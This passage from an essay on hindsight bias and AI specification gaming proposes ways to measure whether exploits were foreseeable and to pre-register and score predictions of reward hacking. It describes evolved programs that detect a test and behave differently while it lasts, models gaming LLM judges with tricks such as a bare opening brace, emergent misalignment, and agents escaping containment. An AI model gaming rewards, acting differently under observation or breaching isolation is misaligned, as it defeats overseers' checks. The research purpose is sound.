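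The anecdotes are also recollections, some of them about work from the 1990s. A researcher who says in 2018 that a result astonished her years earlier is relying on memory, just like one who says she expected it. Hindsight bias would tend to make her remember less surprise than she felt, while wanting to tell a good story might make her report more.

The design of an experiment sometimes supports a researcher's recollection of being surprised. Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, he measured its speed in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognize the test and stop copying themselves while it lasted. Ofria then made the test inputs resemble those of the normal environment. The programs then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up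 their copying only some of the time, so some of them passed the test and copied themselves faster afterwards. Ofria's account mentions surprise and confusion, which fits the design, since he is unlikely to have built his experiment around a test that he expected the programs to evade.

### Loopholes that designers close in time

When a designer foresees a loophole, she usually closes it before an agent can exploit it. For example, she might notice that a robot arm could collect reward by hovering beside a brick, and change the reward rule before training. Nobody submits such a case to a collection of gaming examples, because there is no exploit to report. These collections therefore greatly overrepresent failures of foresight.

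The Lego paper may contain an example of gaming that was foreseen. Popov and colleagues reward the agent for a finished stack only when the red brick is in the right position relative to the blue one, measured in coordinates that rotate with the blue brick. They explain that this is necessary because the blue brick can move freely. With a simpler rule, an agent might have earned the reward by tilting the blue brick until a badly placed red one counted as stacked. They don't say whether someone on the team predicted this or learned it from a failed run, so if it was predicted, the only trace is one complicated line in the appendix.

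Suppose designers in one field foresee and close 900 of 1,000 loopholes. Agents exploit 30 of the remaining 100, and 20 of those exploits reach a collection. In another field, designers foresee and close only 100 of 1,000. Agents exploit 270 of the remaining 900, but only 20 of those exploits reach a collection because researchers are more embarrassed or less interested. Each collection contains 20 exploits that nobody foresaw, so a reader can't tell from the collections that the first designers caught 90 percent of their loopholes and the second only 10 percent.

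Other omissions bias the figures in the opposite direction. Lehman and colleagues say that researchers usually "report the final successful experiments as if they were all that were performed", so many surprises never become public. They also expect that many stories have been forgotten as researchers retired. People also have more reason to mention their warnings that came true than those that came to nothing. A reader who collected only the successful warnings would overestimate foresight as badly as a reader of the collections would underestimate it.

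The collections therefore can't show whether designers foresee most exploits or hardly any. Either claim would require knowing how many loopholes designers closed in time and how many warnings were not followed by an exploit.

A single team could recover part of this from its own code history. It could count the changes it made to its reward function before the first training run to prevent a particular trick, and compare them with the changes it made after an agent had used one. The first count would be incomplete, because an experienced designer avoids some loopholes without ever writing down the faulty version.

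## Comparing judges who know the outcome with judges who do not

Often nobody recorded predictions before training. Researchers can still find out how hard an exploit was to foresee by describing the system to people who have never heard what it did and asking how likely they think various behaviors are. Similar people who know about the exploit then say what probabilities they would have given. The difference between the two groups' average probabilities for the exploit is the hindsight inflation for that case. Psychologists call this a hypothetical design. Another common method, the memory design, compares people's earlier predictions with their recollections of them, as Fischhoff and Beyth did with Nixon's trips.

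### A protocol for a past case

A study of a gaming case could work like this:

1. Choose an exploit that few people know about, and obtain the reward code and the simulator as they were before the first training run.
2. Ask a programmer who doesn't know the exploit to describe the task and the reward rule.
3. Recruit people who have trained similar systems. Show all of them the description, ask what they have heard about the project, and drop anyone who names the exploit.
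4. Randomly assign everyone else to an uninformed or an informed group.
5. Give the uninformed judges 30 minutes to list every way an agent might collect reward without doing the task. Collect the lists, then show the judges a fixed set of possible behaviors and ask for the probability of each.
6. Tell the informed judges which behavior occurred. Ask whether they would have listed it, and what probability they would have given each behavior in the same set before training.

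The Lego robot would be a poor choice for this comparison. Many people qualified to judge it have read about the flip, and it's unclear from public accounts what the faulty rule was. An exploit that a laboratory found last month and hasn't yet described to outsiders would be much better.

The Lego case is also old enough that a researcher who has never heard of it has still had years to read about other exploits. She knows more than the designers did about how such systems go wrong, so her list would show what people can foresee now, not what they could foresee in 2017.

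Researchers have to screen judges for prior knowledge of the case before anyone learns the exploit. If they asked afterwards, some informed judges would say they had known about the case all along, which may be hindsight bias. Dropping those judges would remove the most biased people from the informed group only. An open question about what the AI did also works better than "Do you know this case?", because someone who thinks she knows the case but names the wrong behavior can stay in the study.

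Uninformed judges write their lists before they see the fixed set, because it would give them ideas. The lists and the probabilities can give very different pictures, as in these invented results:

| Measure | Uninformed judges | Informed judges, "would have" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who list the exploit | 8% | 40% | 32 points |
| Average probability of the exploit | 12% | 21% | 9 points |

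The top row shows that hardly anyone would have thought of the exploit. The bottom row alone would suggest only that hindsight made a fairly small risk seem modestly larger. As in a search of old notes, someone who doesn't know the outcome should decide which entries count as naming the exploit.

### Why some judges should hear about a false exploit

Fischhoff (1975) gave three of his four informed groups endings that had not happened. Researchers studying the Lego robot could similarly tell some judges that the arm turned the brick over, others that it knocked the brick into the air, and others that it propped the brick against its neighbor. They would then compare the probability each group gave for the behavior it was told about with the probability uninformed judges gave for the same behavior.

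If only the judges who heard the true story gave higher probabilities, that would suggest that some of them had recognized the case despite the screening, or that something about the real exploit made it unusually easy to accept. If the false stories raised probabilities by about as much, hearing that a behavior had occurred would be enough to explain the increase.

The false exploits have to be believable to people who know the field. The researchers should check in the simulator that each one is physically possible and would earn the reward. They will find it harder to be sure that an agent could have learned an exploit, so they might prefer behaviors that appeared in other training runs.

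Researchers who mislead judges have a duty to correct them afterwards, and a brief correction may not be enough. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1980 experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which people explained data showing that risk-taking helped or harmed firefighters. The participants kept believing the conclusion even after learning that the data were fake. A study of exploits should therefore not ask judges to explain a false exploit, and should tell them at the end what the system really did.

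It is also best to tell informed judges what the exploit was without explaining why it happened. Munnich and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Wong in which people read about 12 experiments on teaching methods, each with either its actual result or the opposite one. Adding an explanation made the results seem more obvious. If informed judges also read an explanation of the loophole, the study would measure the combined effect of the outcome and the explanation. That may be worth measuring, since most people learn about exploits with an explanation attached, but doing so requires a separate group of judges.

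### How many judges a study needs

The number of judges a study needs depends on the smallest effect it should be able to detect. Researchers usually test at the 5 percent level, so if knowing the outcome had no effect, chance would still produce a significant result 5 percent of the time. They commonly aim for 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of a significant result if the effect is as large as they assumed.

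The calculation uses *d*, the effect size from the replications and meta-analyses. With *n* judges in each group, the measured *d* varies by chance around the true one with a standard error of about √(2/*n*). A result is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80 percent of results to pass that mark, the true value has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So *d* must equal 2.8 × √(2/*n*), which gives

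*n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² = 15.68 / *d*²

| Assumed *d* | Source of the assumption | Judges in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Lower end of Mandel's results with inventions | 25 |
| 0.6 | Chen and colleagues' replication | 44 |
| 0.4 | About the average in meta-analyses | 98 |
| 0.12 | Pooled result of the Brazilian replication | About 1,090 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many judges. A study planned for the average effect would need 196 qualified people who hadn't heard of the case, which is difficult but perhaps possible for a common type of system. A study planned for the Brazilian figure would need almost 2,200, and there may not be that many people in the world who have trained simulated robot arms.

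For the open lists, about 100 judges per group would also be enough to detect a difference if 10 percent of uninformed judges listed an exploit and 25 percent of informed judges said they would have listed it.

Using false exploits need not multiply the number of judges. To estimate the average inflation over four exploits, the researchers can divide 98 informed judges among the four stories, about 25 per story, because every uninformed judge gives a probability for all four. They need 98 informed judges per story only to measure the inflation for each exploit separately.

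Giving each judge several cases, some with the exploit revealed and some without, also reduces the number of judges needed. Differences between people who habitually give high probabilities and people who give low ones largely cancel out. But this design measures the average inflation across the cases, which may not settle a dispute about any one case. Judges who have just read about three exploits will also look harder for a fourth, so the order of the cases should vary.

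### What a small expert panel can show

Most teams that want outside opinions will find only 10 or 20 experts. With 10 uninformed and 10 informed judges, a study has only about one chance in seven of detecting a *d* of 0.4. If it measured exactly 0.4, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly −0.5 to 1.3, which is consistent with no hindsight inflation, an average amount or a very large one.

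It would be better to put all the experts in the uninformed group and ask them to list the exploits they expect. If eight out of ten name the exploit, the confidence interval for the share of similar experts who would name it runs from about 44 to 97 percent. That is good evidence that the exploit was foreseeable, even without a comparison with informed judges.

If none of ten experts names the exploit, that doesn't prove that a design team had no realistic chance of thinking of it. Even if 26 percent of such experts would have thought of it, there is a 5 percent chance that ten randomly chosen ones would all miss it. If each member of a five-person team independently had the same 26 percent chance, the chance that at least one would think of it is about 78 percent. With 30 experts, a 5 percent chance that all of them miss it corresponds to a share of about 10 percent, which lowers the team's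 chance to about 40 percent.

These figures assume that the panel resembles the people in the claim. A panel of the designers' friends, or of specialists in finding loopholes, would give a misleading answer whatever its size. Being asked to look for problems also gives the experts on the panel an advantage over a designer who thinks her reward rule is finished.

### The survey on emergent misalignment

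The closest precedent in AI research is a survey of experts that Betley and colleagues ran before publishing their work on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior they found in language models trained on insecure code. Researchers who later reproduced the behavior in smaller models write that the responses showed it was highly unexpected.

This was a case of unexpected generalization, not specification gaming. The survey is evidence that experts can fail to foresee what a model will learn beyond its training task, but it doesn't show how well they can find loopholes in a reward rule.

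Even so, the survey is evidence that the specific result wasn't obvious to people in the field. The forum participant who claimed to have expected something like it may still be right, because one person may expect what most experts don't.

The later researchers mention the survey in one sentence, without the number of experts, the questions or the probabilities. They also don't mention any experts who knew the result, so the sentence can't be used to estimate hindsight inflation. Someone could now give the same questions to researchers who know the result and ask what they would have answered without knowing it. This comparison would be weaker than a randomized one, because the field has learned much since then and the new respondents might differ from the old ones.

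One member of Betley's team has described how they found the effect, and the story fits the survey. The researcher had been testing whether a model trained on insecure code could report that it wrote such code, and also asked how aligned it was with human values. The model gave itself a surprisingly low rating. A colleague suggested asking it for a napalm recipe. It refused, but then gave a plainly hostile answer to a question about humans and AIs. The researcher doesn't know why they asked about alignment and thinks the team was very lucky. With 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, the effect would have been so weak that they would probably have missed it. This is a recollection and may be inaccurate, but a team that had expected the result would probably not have needed so much luck to find it.

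A reader of the later group's work objected that the effect was smaller than the group had claimed. The reader said the original model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on questions the group had selected by a process it didn't share. On questions fixed in advance, the rate was only 5.7 percent, about the same as the 5.2 percent for a "jailbroken" model, whose safeguards against harmful requests no longer worked. An openly available model had rates of 4 to 5 percent on both sets.

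If these figures are right, experts who doubted that a model would turn malicious in general may have been largely correct, because on fresh questions it mostly didn't. Their answers would then be evidence that a strong version of the result was hard to foresee, but only weak evidence about whether a version in which one answer in 20 goes wrong was hard to foresee.

The later researchers had a partial reply. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, nearly all of them coherent. The commenter objected that the new training data resembled the test questions much more closely, since both consisted of advice in plain English, whereas the original models had to generalize from code to advice. The researchers answered that recommending the wrong vitamin is still very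 different from telling someone to murder their husband. By then the two sides disagreed mainly about what "broad" means.

Researchers can avoid this argument by defining the measure before anyone answers the survey. Experts could estimate the chance that a model trained on 6,000 pieces of insecure code would give misaligned answers to at least 5 percent of a listed set of unrelated questions, and the chance that it would do so for at least 20 percent. An expert could then give the first a 40 percent chance and the second 3 percent, a distinction that would be lost if the only choices were "surprised" and "not surprised."

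### When every judge knows the outcome

When a company investigates an exploit, all the available judges may already know about it. Fischhoff found that telling students to ignore the outcome did little to reduce their hindsight bias. Other researchers have looked for more effective exercises, most of which make people think about outcomes that didn't happen.

In the best-known exercise, Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) studied how people judge scientific results. They were concerned about a complaint researchers still hear, that a finding was so predictable nobody needed to run the experiment. In three experiments, people who knew a result tended to believe they had known all along what the study would find.

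Participants read how an experiment worked. The hindsight group then learned its result, while the foresight group considered the same result as a possibility. The hindsight group found the result less surprising and thought it more likely to happen again in a repeat of the experiment.

This comparison accounts for legitimate learning, because the foresight group had to suppose the same result, which should have led them to revise their estimates in the same way. What the result taught people about the next attempt therefore can't explain the difference that remained.

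A study of AI exploits could use the same question. Uninformed designers would be asked to suppose that one agent flips the brick, then estimate the chance that a second agent will too. Informed designers would learn that the first agent did flip it, then estimate the same chance. A designer who started with the Beta(1, 9) distribution should answer about 18 percent in either group. If informed designers averaged 35 percent and uninformed designers 18, the extra 17 points would come from knowing that the flip really happened. That difference would measure something close to the inevitability impression, since the question concerns what such agents do rather than what anybody could have known.

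Slovic and Fischhoff then asked people who knew a result to explain how the experiment could have produced the opposite one. According to a summary by Munnich and colleagues, this reduced hindsight bias but did not remove it. FORRT's atlas lists only one replication of Slovic and Fischhoff, and it repeated the first of their three experiments, so it is hard to say how large a reduction to expect today.

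For the Lego robot, the opposite result would be that the arm learned to lift properly, which the faulty rule also rewarded. Writing down how that could have happened takes two minutes and corrects the impression that the rule allowed only one outcome.

In 1988, Arkes and colleagues tried a similar exercise with neuropsychologists. Those who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis in a case showed hindsight bias less often than those who gave no reasons. This version may suit exploits better, because training can go wrong in many ways and there isn't always a single opposite result. In 1987, Davies tried to restore people's earlier point of view by having them revisit thoughts they had noted before they knew the outcome. That also helped, but it requires notes, and a team with good notes has less need of the exercise.

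Long lists of alternatives backfired for Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker in *When debiasing backfires*. A 2004 study by Hirt and colleagues, which Munnich and colleagues describe, suggests that the alternatives should also be easy to picture. When people made predictions about a basketball division, imagining that a different strong team would win reduced their bias toward the favorite more than imagining that a weak one would. This worked for people who enjoy thinking hard, and carried over to their judgments about football and television comedies.

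Experiments by Munnich and colleagues suggest that asking people to consider alternative outcomes may reduce hindsight bias so much that researchers have little left to measure. In two experiments, 112 online workers and 166 psychology students read about four studies, on subjects such as television and language delay. Some participants learned the results, some also read explanations, and some learned neither. All of them explained how each study might have come out differently before rating how surprising the actual result was. Neither experiment showed much sign of hindsight bias.

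The researchers suggest that explaining the alternatives may have removed the bias, but their experiments can't confirm this because every group did the exercise. The groups were also fairly small, with about 37 people each in one experiment and 55 in the other. A simple comparison of two groups would detect a *d* of 0.4 only about 40 percent of the time in the first experiment and 55 percent in the second, so the researchers could easily have missed a real bias.

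More optimistically, a recent study suggests that telling people about the bias may be enough to counter it. In *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) asked 52 novices and 49 forensic professionals to rate the risk that an offender in a case description would offend again. Novices showed significant hindsight bias, and an exercise to raise their awareness of it was effective. The professionals, who already knew more about such biases, showed no significant bias.

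The study by Weber and colleagues is too small to show that experienced AI researchers would be similarly immune to hindsight bias. Weber and colleagues divided each sample among three conditions, which leaves about 16 or 17 people in each if the division was even. Comparing two groups of that size would detect a *d* of 0.4 only about one time in five, so the study would usually find no bias among the professionals even if they had an average amount. The novices' improvement is more interesting, but it conflicts with a larger body of work in which warnings made no discernible difference. Weber and colleagues call the study exploratory.

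For a group that already knows the exploit, the evidence favors a short exercise before anyone estimates how likely it was. Each person writes down how the agent might have learned the intended behavior and one other exploit it might have found, with a reason for each. They work separately so that the first person to speak doesn't supply everyone's alternatives. Their estimates will probably still be too high, and shouldn't replace estimates from people who don't know what happened.

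### Language models as uninformed judges

If a language model's training data end in March, they can't include an exploit first described in June. The model is also inexpensive to query and available at short notice, and unlike a human judge, it can answer the same question again with no memory of its previous answer. These properties make it an attractive replacement for experts who are hard to find.

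When a model serves as the judge who doesn't know the outcome, the main danger is that later information leaks into its answers. A developer's stated cutoff date may cover most of a model's training text but not material added in later rounds of training. The exploit may also have appeared in a talk, a draft or a code comment months before its official publication. A model with a search tool can look up the answer, and restricting the search to pages with early dates doesn't reliably prevent this, because people edit old pages without changing the date.

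Judges who have not been told the outcome can still guess it from the question, or from a description written by someone who knows the exploit. Even when the description is neutral, asking how an agent might game a reward hints that one did, since people seldom ask this about rewards that worked. The test should therefore include reward rules with no known exploit, described in the same way.

The researchers can detect some leaks by asking the model, before describing the reward rule, about the project by name and about unrelated events from the months between its cutoff and the exploit's publication. Correct answers would disqualify the model, but wrong answers are only weak evidence that it doesn't know the outcome, because a model may fail to recall a story when asked directly and still be influenced by it when estimating a probability. False exploits can also help detect leaks. If uninformed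 people consider the real exploit and three false ones about equally likely, but the model rates the real one much more likely, it may have seen the outcome, or it may just be a better judge.

Researchers also cannot reach the required sample size by asking one model 98 times. The answers would show how much that model's output varies, just as asking one engineer on 98 days would show how much her opinion varies. Using several models helps only partly, because developers train them on much of the same text.

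Even a model with no leaked information has different knowledge from the designer. Every language model able to judge the Lego reward was trained on data from long after 2017, so none can substitute for that team. For a recent exploit, the model may have been trained on hundreds of accounts of gaming that the designer never read, but the designer had watched the arm move and knew which parts of the simulator behaved oddly. She also had a deadline, and perhaps nobody asked her to spend half an hour thinking of ways to game the reward.

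If a model lists an exploit, that doesn't mean the designer should have thought of it. The list is more useful for judging the team's precautions, provided that the team had access to the model before training. Suppose researchers give such a model only the original reward code, ask it 20 times for ten possible exploits, and find the real one in 15 of the lists. The team could then probably have had a written warning after a few minutes' work. Whether the warning would have helped depends on what the other nine suggestions on each list were and how long they would have taken to check.

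## Registering predictions before training and scoring them

A *pre-registered prediction* is a prediction recorded, with a date and rules for judging it, before the result exists or before the predictor knows it. If the Lego team had registered predictions in 2017, nobody would now have to search old messages or find robotics researchers who have never heard of the flip to judge whether it was predictable. A register also keeps failed predictions, which people tend to forget.

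### The procedure

Suppose a team is about to train ten simulated arms to stack bricks under a new reward rule. It could register predictions like this:

1. Freeze the environment, the reward rule and the training plan. The plan states how many agents the team will train, for how long, and how it will look for exploits.
2. Collect independent lists. Each predictor gets the same material, works alone, and gives a probability to every exploit she names. Her last entry is "something not listed".
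3. Date the lists and seal them.
4. Train the agents according to the plan.
5. Ask people who haven't seen the lists to describe the exploits that occurred.
6. Match the descriptions to the entries and score the predictions.

If the team changes the reward rule after collecting the lists of predictions, it should record the change and cancel the affected predictions, since those were about a different system.

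"Something not listed" means that at least one exploit will occur that matches none of the predictor's other entries. Judging by the fault-tree experiments, most people will give this too low a probability. A team that repeats the procedure can measure how much it underestimates this probability and adjust its later predictions.

A team can seal its list of predictions without publishing it. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) explains that researchers can keep a preregistration private until they finish the work, and its time stamp still shows when they had the idea. A team can also publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string of characters that would come out differently if anyone altered the file.

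The people in step 5 should look equally hard for every kind of exploit. If they know that someone predicted an upside-down brick, they will check for one, and listed exploits will turn up more often than unlisted ones. To avoid this, they could first watch a random sample of attempts that earned reward and describe anything the designers would not have wanted. The team can then search for each listed exploit, as long as it reports those results separately.

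### Writing the entries

A registered prediction must be as precise as a checkable claim that a behavior was predictable. An entry for the new stacking robot might read, "There is a 3 percent probability that, at the end of training, at least one of the ten agents will collect the grasping reward in more than 10 percent of attempts by turning the red brick over on the table."

The same predictor might also register a broader prediction, at 15 percent probability, that at least one agent will collect the grasping reward that often without holding the brick. The team should score broad and narrow predictions separately, because otherwise a single flip would count as two successes.

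A limit of about ten entries per person is reasonable. Without a limit, a predictor can list hundreds of possibilities and take credit for whichever occurs. With a limit of two or three, she would leave out the unlikely exploits, which people most often disagree about later.

### Choosing the predictors

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, the economists DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and nonexperts to forecast how people would perform a task under 15 arrangements of pay and psychological incentives. The average of the experts' forecasts came close to the results and was more accurate than 96 percent of the individual forecasts. An expert's citations, academic rank, field and experience with similar settings were unrelated to accuracy.

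DellaVigna and other economists then set up the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers describe a planned study and collect forecasts of its result. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analyzed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024, which drew 53,298 forecasts. For the 66 projects with results, forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to the actual effect. Expertise in the study's field did not make forecasts more accurate. More confident forecasters were less accurate. Some forecasters did consistently well across studies.

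A team should therefore recruit several predictors and average their probabilities, without giving extra weight to the most senior or the most confident. An average can't include an exploit that nobody named. These studies could not reveal that limit because their forecasters knew which treatments they were judging. One solution is to hold two rounds, as with the uninformed judges of a past case. After the predictors have sealed their own lists, a coordinator merges them, removes duplicates, and asks everyone for a probability for each entry.

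Designers should write lists of expected exploits too if the team wants to know what designers can foresee. The team should score their lists separately, because a designer who writes down an exploit may fix the reward before training.

### Whether the designers see the lists

Designers who read a convincing registered prediction will normally close the loophole. This is good engineering, but it means nobody can tell whether an agent would have used the exploit. The same gap distorts published collections of gaming examples.

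A sealed list avoids the problem if someone outside the team keeps it until training ends. However, the team may then waste a training run on a fault that somebody had already described in writing. That may be acceptable when the agent only moves a simulated brick, but not when it controls real machinery. The keeper therefore needs a rule, agreed beforehand, for warning the designers about any entry that describes harm outside the simulation. The team then marks that entry as untested.

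Alternatively, the designers can read the lists and correct the main system while an unpatched copy trains in isolation. This can double the computing required, and the isolation may fail, because an agent capable enough to find unexpected exploits in its reward may also find one in its container. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face as a sign of how hard it has become to fix every loophole in advance.

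### Matching entries to exploits

Hindsight bias can return when someone compares the registered predictions with the results. Suppose a prediction reads, "The arm takes advantage of how the simulator measures the brick." Before training, this could have described almost any fault in the reward, including faults in the terms for reaching and stacking, but someone who has just watched the arm turn the brick over will probably think it predicted the flip.

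The people who match entries to exploits should therefore not know who wrote an entry, what probability it had, or which exploits occurred. The team can hide which exploits occurred by mixing their descriptions with descriptions of invented ones. It can also add decoy entries, written after the event in the style of the real entries. Whoever writes the decoys must know which exploits occurred, to avoid describing one by accident. If the matchers pair many decoys with real exploits, they are reading the entries too generously.

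Suppose the merged list has 20 entries, not counting "something not listed", and the ten agents use 8 different exploits. The matchers pair 5 of these exploits each with a different entry. The predictors then anticipated 5 of the 8 exploits (62.5 percent), and 5 of the 20 entries came true (25 percent). A report should give both figures, because a critic of the designers would quote the first and a defender would quote the second.

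Now suppose the matchers also saw 20 decoys and paired 2 of them with real exploits. About 2 of the 5 matches to real predictions may be equally loose, which would mean the predictors anticipated only 3 of 8 exploits, or 37.5 percent. This correction is rough because it assumes the decoys are as vague as the real predictions.

Two matchers should work separately so that the team can report how often they agree. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), two people blindly sorted a language model's answers into 14 known types of cheating, using exact definitions, and agreed on all 30 answers that both labeled. Matchers who compare free-form entries with free-form descriptions will agree less often, and the entries they disagree about are probably too vague to count.

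### Scoring the probabilities

Counting matches treats a 50 percent forecast and a 1 percent forecast as equal successes if both exploits occur. Scoring rules take the probabilities into account. For a forecast *p* of a single event, the two usual rules are:

- Brier score: (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not
- Logarithmic score: −ln(*p*) if the event occurred, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it did not

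Lower is better for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit, so a forecaster who gives zero probability to an exploit that then occurs gets an infinite logarithmic score.

Yudkowsky writes in his post on hindsight bias that the test of a model is how much probability it assigned to what happened. Suppose a predictor registered a 10 percent chance for an exploit that later occurred. Her Brier score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and her logarithmic score is −ln(0.1) = 2.30. If the forecast had not been registered and she later remembered it as 50 percent, her scores would improve to 0.25 and 0.69.

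The table gives the 20 entries from the example invented probabilities.

| Registered probability | Entries | Came true | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 6 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| 5% | 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| All entries | 20 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.45 |

If the probabilities had been accurate, 3.7 entries would have come true on average, so the predictors were slightly too cautious, or unlucky. Three of the eight exploits matched none of the specific predictions, so the "something not listed" entry also came true. A predictor who gave that entry a 30 percent chance would get a Brier score of 0.49 and a log score of 1.20 for it.

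Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an exploit has probability *p* but reports *q*, her expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Her report affects only the second term, which is smallest when *q* = *p*.

However, an honest predictor can still improve her average Brier score by listing things that will obviously not happen. If she added 80 absurd exploits to the example at 1 percent each, and none occurred, her average would fall from 0.14 to 0.03 with no gain in foresight. The share of entries that came true would also fall, from 25 to 5 percent, which would reveal the padding. Limiting the number of entries reduces this problem, and comparing predictors on the same merged list removes most of it.

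Scores also need a baseline. *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* describes two tournaments in which teams of social scientists registered monthly forecasts for a year on subjects such as political polarization and life satisfaction. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical models. For exploits, a simple baseline is the share of entries that came true in a team's earlier projects. If that share was 15 percent, a forecaster who gave every new entry 15 percent would score 0.20 in the example. The predictors' 0.14 is better than that, so they knew something about which exploits were likely.

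### Pre-registration in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers already have some experience with pre-registering experiments. According to *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), researchers record their hypotheses, design and planned analysis before they start, follow the plan as closely as possible, and report any departures. This is meant to stop them from trying many analyses and presenting the one that worked. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes the same problem in deep learning, when people search through a model's settings until they get the result they want.

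In 2020, a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had reviewers judge experimental plans before results existed. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) reports interviews with researchers about a lighter procedure. Several liked that it protected against choosing a measure of success after seeing the results. One enthusiastic participant worried that it would not have suited an earlier exploratory analysis that had led to important insights, and pointed out that registration guarantees nothing unless authors follow the plans they registered.

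Registering predictions about exploits restricts a team less than registering an analysis, because the team can still explore its results however it likes. But both are less useful if people can hide their failures. For example, a group could register predictions for 20 training runs and publish only the best three. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes one remedy, a public catalogue of plans that researchers can only add to, so any reader can see when a result is missing.

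### Forecasts of reward hacking in 2026

In 2026, several groups tried to predict reward hacking, a common name for specification gaming during training. Lyu and colleagues came closest to the procedure described here. They trained a small language model on math problems and used a second language model to judge whether each answer was correct. Some judges accept an answer that is only an opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers took 14 such patterns from earlier papers and tried to predict which one the model would exploit first.

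Before training, the researchers measured how often the model produced a pattern and how often the judge accepted it, then multiplied the two. In one run, the model claimed authority for an answer, for instance by mentioning an advanced algorithm, 2.13 percent of the time, and the judge accepted 61 percent of such answers. With 256 answers in each training step, the expected reward from this pattern was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 per step. Another pattern fooled the judge 90 percent of the time, but the model produced it so rarely that its expected reward was only about 1.4 per step. The researchers predicted that the model would exploit claims of authority first, starting at about step 82. The model did exploit them first, starting at step 60, which was within the registered range of 44 to 153.

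Before each of ten training runs, the researchers recorded which pattern they expected the model to exploit. In six runs, they correctly predicted the first pattern it exploited. In the other four, they blocked one pattern, as a designer would after finding a loophole, and predicted what the model would exploit instead. They were right in three of these. Predictions based only on the judge's weaknesses would have been wrong in all four.

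Choosing among 14 published patterns is much easier than coming up with the upside-down brick in advance. The researchers had also planted the patterns in the model's training examples, because only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers fit any of the 14. For the six perfect predictions, they had first checked that each forecast was statistically stable and dropped a pair of patterns that failed. The six runs therefore show how the method performs on clear cases.

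The four blocked runs also suggest another way to deal with designers who read the lists. The designers close the predicted loopholes they find convincing, and the predictors register a new list for the corrected reward. The new list is useful because closing a loophole may not help for long. In two of these runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the model had exploited first in an earlier run, and the model turned to a different pattern only 10 and 20 steps later than in the earlier run.

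*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) reports predictions about whether changes to training would suppress hacking. Before 16 runs, the researchers predicted whether late hacking would stay below 2 percent or reach at least 10 percent, and 13 predictions held. In one run where they had predicted suppression, hacking ended at 2.19 percent, and they reported that it missed the threshold they had fixed beforehand. Without that threshold, it would have been easy to call the result a success in hindsight. They also reported that their registered predictions failed in a pilot study outside the 16 runs. Always predicting the more common result might also have been right in well over half the runs, so it would be a useful baseline.

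Deng and colleagues predicted when hacking would take over. They built a simulator from ten training runs of a small model and used it on eight unfamiliar training plans for a larger one. Its predictions of the typical step at which half of the model's answers became hacks had an error of 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for estimates based on five real runs of each plan. The researchers kept the results of the eight plans out of the simulator, but they did not seal their forecasts, so they could have chosen among versions of the simulator after seeing how each one scored. In a test closer to a real forecast, they used the simulator to choose four orders for the training problems, then trained models using those orders. Hacking took over, on average, 96.6 percent later than under four other orders.

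All of these groups predicted exploits they already knew how to detect. The research group EleutherAI has worked on the harder problem of estimating how likely a model is to hack when hacks are too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. If a model gives N answers during training and its probability of hacking on each one were far below 1/N, training would be very unlikely to produce a model that hacks. The probability is difficult to estimate because many different texts can amount to the same hack.

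Language models might also predict their own behavior. Researchers have trained models to answer questions about how they would behave after further training on given examples. The researchers used 100 subjects on which people seek advice, such as careers and finance, and asked how training on slightly harmful advice in one subject would affect answers in another. A model with 4 billion parameters predicted this better than every method they compared it with, except doing the training itself, but a model with 0.5 billion parameters did not.

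The researchers say they have not validated the method on cases that are hard to predict. Anyone who has seen harmful advice spread from one subject to another can guess that it will spread to a third. The researchers looked for harder cases but could not reproduce any surprising generalization in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The method might eventually supply entries for a register with little effort, but nobody has shown that it could have predicted a result like emergent misalignment, which the surveyed experts had not expected.

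Predictions are easier to score if the outcome is a choice from a fixed list. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses questions with four answers, exactly one of which is misaligned. In one question, a student says he will judge advice on his research paper by how many relevant references it includes, and the misaligned answer recommends adding many references whether or not they are relevant. A forecaster can predict how often a model will pick that answer, and nobody has to decide afterwards whether the model's behavior matches a description.

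### A public test suite

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight tests that forecasters could practice on. In one, a model has to summarize several articles, but one of the files is empty. The model can report the problem or invent a summary that passes a crude automatic check. In another, a model that handles sales can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

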